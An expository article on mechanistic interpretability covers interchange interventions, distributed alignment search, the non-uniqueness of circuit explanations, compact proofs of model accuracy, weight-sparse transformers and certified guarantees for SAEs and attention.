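A method's score should be compared with what a useless match would score. In the benchmark, one proposed variable for two-digit addition is the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, nothing is carried in the source, so the swap should change the answer from 42 to 32. About half the swaps use random sources, and half of those shouldn't change the answer, so a part that did nothing would still score about 25 per cent. For Gemma 2 2B, every method averaged between 30 and 33 per cent, which Mueller and colleagues count as no better than chance. They also leave out every prompt that the model gets wrong, so even a perfect score would not explain the model's mistakes.

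### Learning where the variables are

A variable may be spread across several neurons. Suppose two neurons store a + b along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and c along (0.8, −0.6), and later layers add the two amounts. The base activation is then (4.2, 0.6) and the source activation is (10.2, 3.6). Copying the first neuron's value from the source gives an answer of 14.4, which fits neither algorithm. Copying only the amount along (0.6, 0.8) changes the base activation to (7.8, 5.4) and gives an answer of 12.

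Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such directions by training. It rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between runs, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. Because training favors any direction that produces the right effect, the method may activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Researchers at least have to measure accuracy on swaps not used in training.

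This method located variables best in the benchmark. In one multiple-choice task, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. For the position variable in Gemma 2 2B, learned directions averaged 79 per cent across layers, compared with 56 per cent for selected neurons and 48 per cent for selected SAE features. Learned directions had an advantage because the method constructs them for this one variable. Neurons have no such advantage, so comparing SAE features with neurons is more informative about SAEs.

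### Counting the explanations that pass

If these criteria identified how a network works, only one explanation of a behaviour should meet them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to try every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

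They first deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, which often works in more than one way. For example, if a neuron adds its two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

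Next they worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. They tested only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed for XOR. Both fitted, and in total there were 159 different ways to place their variables in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one perfect placement, and none had only one circuit reading.

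The circuit counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. A circuit only had to reproduce the behaviour to be counted, so one with an idle connection counted as a separate explanation, even though it would fail the third condition. XOR is also easy to reproduce, because it has only four possible inputs apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models do far more than four things at once, so their behaviour may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody can count the explanations in a network of that size.

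Neither point solves the problem with the 159 placements, which passed a test of interventions as well as outputs. The ambiguity also remained with more realistic data. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### When the alignment does the work

Distributed alignment search only rotates the activation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the transformation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

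1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so that different inputs always give different activations.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The adding network helps show why this is true. By the second assumption, the activation for (4, 5, 6) differs from that for any other input, so a flexible enough transformation can assign it the value a + b = 9. After the swap, the algorithm predicts 12. By the third assumption, some activation leads to 12, and the transformation can be built to return that activation. The swap then succeeds even if the network never adds a to b, because the transformation does the adding.

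The theorem shows that such a transformation exists but not that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as the transformation in their experiments. They also dropped the fifth assumption by including networks that can't do the task. For the indirect-object task, they used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights and a simple algorithm whose one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. With an eight-layer transformation, the accuracy was close to 100 per cent even for models with random weights, so the test appeared to confirm the algorithm in models that couldn't do the task.

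Training did not always succeed. On a task about whether pairs of numbers are equal, one algorithm copies the first number and works out everything else from it. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of transformation, though Sutter and colleagues think a larger transformation would have worked. The claim that any network fits any algorithm is proven for unlimited transformations, but it is only partly true of those that researchers have trained.

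### What could narrow the choice?

The proof doesn't apply if the transformation is restricted to rotations. In the Pythia experiment, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own ability. But restricting the transformation this way assumes that networks store variables along directions, which is part of what researchers want to find out, and there is good evidence that some variables are stored in other ways. Even a rotation may learn some of the task itself, since Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy with a rotation was sometimes higher than the model's own.

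Another safeguard is to test the alignment on new kinds of input. The flexible transformations did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in their training. This suggests that they had memorised facts about particular names, and it is a good reason to insist on such tests. But the tests would miss a transformation that had learned to add, because it would work on new numbers too, even though the transformation would be doing the addition attributed to the network.

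Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation that passes. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, transformations with one or two layers became enough, whereas the random version had needed more. That difference is informative even if near-perfect accuracy with eight layers is not, so a random network is a useful control here too. But nobody has a rule for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler transformation. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier and never settled it. Méloux and colleagues add that it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node, and that in their small networks, choosing by simplicity still did not leave a single explanation.

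The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that if an explanation predicts what a network will do and how to change it, it may not matter that other explanations do too.

This is reasonable for explanations that predict the same result for every experiment, but many of the rivals here do not. One of the two greater-than circuits in Llama contains 25 edges that the smaller one leaves out. If the smaller circuit fully accounts for the task, switching off those edges should not change the model's answers, and anyone with the model can test this.

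## Can a claimed mechanism be proved from the weights?

The circuit tests described so far run a network on only some inputs. A proof from the weights can cover every possible input, but it needs an exact statement to prove, such as "this network answers at least 95 per cent of these questions correctly".

A claim such as "this is how the network does the task" is much harder to prove, because it isn't clear what the proof would have to show. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an indirect test. Researchers use the claimed mechanism to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. They then judge the mechanism by how short the proof is and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real one.

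### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP sublayer. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

Each of the four positions can hold any of 64 numbers, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them, and the results prove its exact accuracy. This brute-force proof needs no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. With five positions, there would be more than a billion inputs. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

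In the mechanism that the researchers found, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 49, 20, 3, then 50 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the network copies 50 most strongly.

Knowing something about how the network works makes a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues proved that networks of this design must give the right answer for an input if they do so for certain simpler inputs. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (10, 20, 50, 30), they include (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). Roughly speaking, a mixture of 10 and 20 can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The number of cases to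 check is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The proof took about 2²⁵ arithmetic operations instead of 2⁴⁷, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

Gross and colleagues also wrote 100 strategies for still shorter proofs, making 102 in total. These use more of the mechanism. For example, numbers well below the largest get so little attention that the proof can assume the worst about what they contribute. One such proof needed about 2²¹ operations, a sixteenth as many as the previous one, and guaranteed 70.2 per cent. Others of about that length guaranteed much less, some almost nothing.

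The networks were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whichever proof the researchers used. The guaranteed accuracy falls because a proof must hold even if the parts the explanation leaves out reduce accuracy as much as possible. An ordinary ablation is a far less strict test because it replaces those parts with zeros or typical values.

A low guarantee could therefore reflect either a poor explanation or a clumsy proof. Gross and colleagues have some evidence that the explanation matters. Several of their proof strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fit this assumption more closely. In the clearest case, how well the networks fit the assumption accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee.

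### Small errors that add up

Suppose an explanation is slightly wrong about 100 parts of a network, and each error can shift the output by up to 1 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total error is usually around 10 or less. But a proof has to allow for a total error of 100 unless someone can show that the errors cancel.

Gross and colleagues met this problem even with a single layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices together, and one simple pattern describes the product well. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but a short proof is meant to save that kind of work.

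Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If they are right, researchers could understand every pattern in a network and still be unable to write a compact proof. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases, which would not be proofs in the strict sense.

### Comparing explanations of the same network

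Compact proofs are more useful when researchers disagree about how a network works. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their main example uses the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. For each of the 14,400 ordered pairs of rearrangements, a network with one hidden layer must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing the first and then the second.

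Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues concluded that each neuron deals with a class of answers, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place. When the right answer is outside that class, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside it.

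Wu and colleagues found a structure missing from both accounts. The matrices move a small set of vectors onto one another, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners, and the network has neurons for every pair of these vectors. To test this, they built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose that, for one pair of inputs, it scores the right answer 5 points above any other. If the differences between the two networks' scores can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof counts that input pair as an error. The idealised network treats all input pairs alike, so running it once checks its lead on all of them.

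They tried this on 100 networks. Proofs based on Stander and colleagues' account could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any of them. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. But for about half the networks, these proofs also could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent.

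After these failures, Wu and colleagues looked at the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

Interventions had been worse at telling true explanations from false ones. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by editing the network and watching the output. Wu and colleagues repeated those edits on a network that could not work as Stander and colleagues described, and the results pointed in the same direction. The edits would therefore have supported a false explanation of that network, whereas the attempt to write a proof exposed gaps even in the explanation its authors favoured.

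Still, a guarantee of 0 per cent doesn't refute an explanation. The neurons in all the networks had the properties that both earlier papers described. Stander and colleagues' account seems true, but it leaves too much unspecified, including the exact output weights, so the proof had to assume the worst about these details. Wu and colleagues also had to turn this rival account into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The comparison would be more convincing if each account's supporters had written its proof.

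A related paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), explains networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It treats the neurons as thin slices under a curve, whose total area is approximately

(2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is a frequency. The cosine is largest when c is the correct sum. People have long known how to bound the error from adding up slices, so this kind of explanation is well suited to proofs.

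### What such a proof establishes

A compact proof establishes that a network with given weights has at least a certain accuracy over a stated set of inputs, but it can't by itself show that the explanation used in the proof is true. Wu and colleagues require the program that calculates the guaranteed accuracy to give a valid answer whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can lower the guarantee but can't make it wrong.

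The argument for the explanation is still an inference, but a good one, because a short proof with a high guarantee would be surprising if the explanation had missed how the network works. The networks that didn't fit Wu and colleagues' account also show that an explanation can fail the test when it should. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the test measures both accuracy and simplicity and works for a mechanism found by any method. But two different explanations could both lead to short proofs with high guarantees, just as several algorithms can fit one small network.

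The proof doesn't establish that labels are correct either. In the network that finds the largest number, the program works on 64 ordered tokens. If the tokens stood for people's ages, the label "attends to larger numbers" would become "attends to older people", and the proof would be the same.

Accuracy also requires a definition of the right answer. We can define the largest of four numbers, but nobody has an exact definition of an honest answer.

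### Networks with very few connections

Another way to reduce inference is to train networks that people can read without a replacement. Researchers at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They argue that circuits built from SAE or transcoder features may partly reflect the tool used to find them. The circuits in their sparse models consist of the network's own neurons and weights.

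The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved an average loss of 0.15 when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off a circuit but left the rest of the model on, performance dropped severely.

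The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second. The model uses that value to choose the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. If this is right, the model should use too few closing brackets on long nested lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The complete model did make this error. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, since few people would have predicted the error from the model's usual answers. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error, but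 this is weaker evidence that they use the same mechanism, because other ways of counting might also get worse on long lists.

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Even these weren't fully separate from the rest of the model. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to other parts, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They also think that fixing the other parts at their average values is an imperfect way to test a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

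The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP sublayer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on another task had a smaller effect.

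When bridges connect the sparse model to an ordinary one, however, the sparse model becomes a replacement model, and its mechanistic faithfulness is again in question. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be seen as an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. Training also rewards the pair for predicting the same text when part of the calculation runs in one model and part in the other. That rules out many differences between the models, but not all, so researchers still have to infer that the ordinary model has a circuit like the one they can read directly in the sparse model.

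### Splitting up the weights

It may also be possible to take apart the weights of an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues mention two such methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition. Both write a network's weights as a sum of simpler components, with the goal that only a few matter on any one input.

If the components add up exactly to the weights, they account for the whole mechanism, unlike SAE features. But many sets of components have the same sum. A weight of 5 could be 3 + 2 or 4 + 1, so the method has to choose between them by favoring few active components, much as an SAE does with its sparsity penalty. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* treats finding a readable way to divide up an ordinary model's weights as an open problem.

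### Towards guarantees for language models

Gross and colleagues had to write each kind of proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that rebuilds the activations of several layers from one set of features. At each layer, the limit on the error follows this rule:

new limit = K × old limit + error added at this layer

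K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the upper bound on the total error after ten layers is more than 100. The paper's guarantees are useless for a complete model, but they have some value for single MLP layers.

Much of the added error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. The paper therefore trains crosscoders with a penalty for this, on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's middle layer preserved 63 per cent of what the full set of features achieved, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

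Other researchers prove narrower claims, which cover only inputs near particular examples. Working with image models, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, run a network and a proposed circuit side by side and use existing verification software to prove a limit on how far their outputs can differ for any input within a given distance of an example. They also show that testing the parts of a circuit one at a time can miss idle ones. Suppose a circuit combines three parts by XOR, and the first computes the right answer while the other two are identical and cancel out. Removing either identical part makes the answer wrong, so each seems necessary, but removing both leaves the answer unchanged.

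For language models, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, hold for all sufficiently small changes to an input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar methods to SAEs and transcoders. To show why ordinary tests may not be enough, they replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym. In the worst layer, only eight or nine of the 20 strongest features of a GPT-2 SAE stayed among the top 20, compared with about 15 for a Gemma 2 2B SAE. The instability may not come from the SAE, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token in 21 per cent of such cases.

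Ladner and Althoff then proved upper limits on the reconstruction error for whole regions of activations around a sentence. Both the limits and the largest errors they could actually produce were higher in GPT-2's later layers, so overly cautious proofs don't explain the increase. Retraining the SAE at layer 6 with these proofs in mind lowered the limit by about 90 per cent, but they could still guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. They write that retraining restores an interpretation that safety auditors can act on, which seems premature. A limit on reconstruction error also supports only the claim that the features fit the activations.

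These proofs cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff based each layer's region on sampled activations, because current software can't follow every possible change through the whole model. To join the proofs, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the region they checked for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small. GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, so an end-to-end proof for a frontier model is much further away.

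*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme to address the errors caused by what explanations leave out. It would use ideas from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to work out which small-scale details matter at a larger scale. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because most of the molecular detail doesn't affect the pressure. If something similar is true of networks, researchers might be able to limit the total error from everything an explanation ignores, without assuming that all the errors add up in the same direction.

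Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks strictly fit the physical theory, and they would accept diagnostics where guarantees cannot be obtained. They would also have to define "larger scale" for a network. In physics, scale usually refers to distance or energy. For language models, they list several candidates, including the length of the text and patterns in the activations, and they consider how to combine them a central problem.
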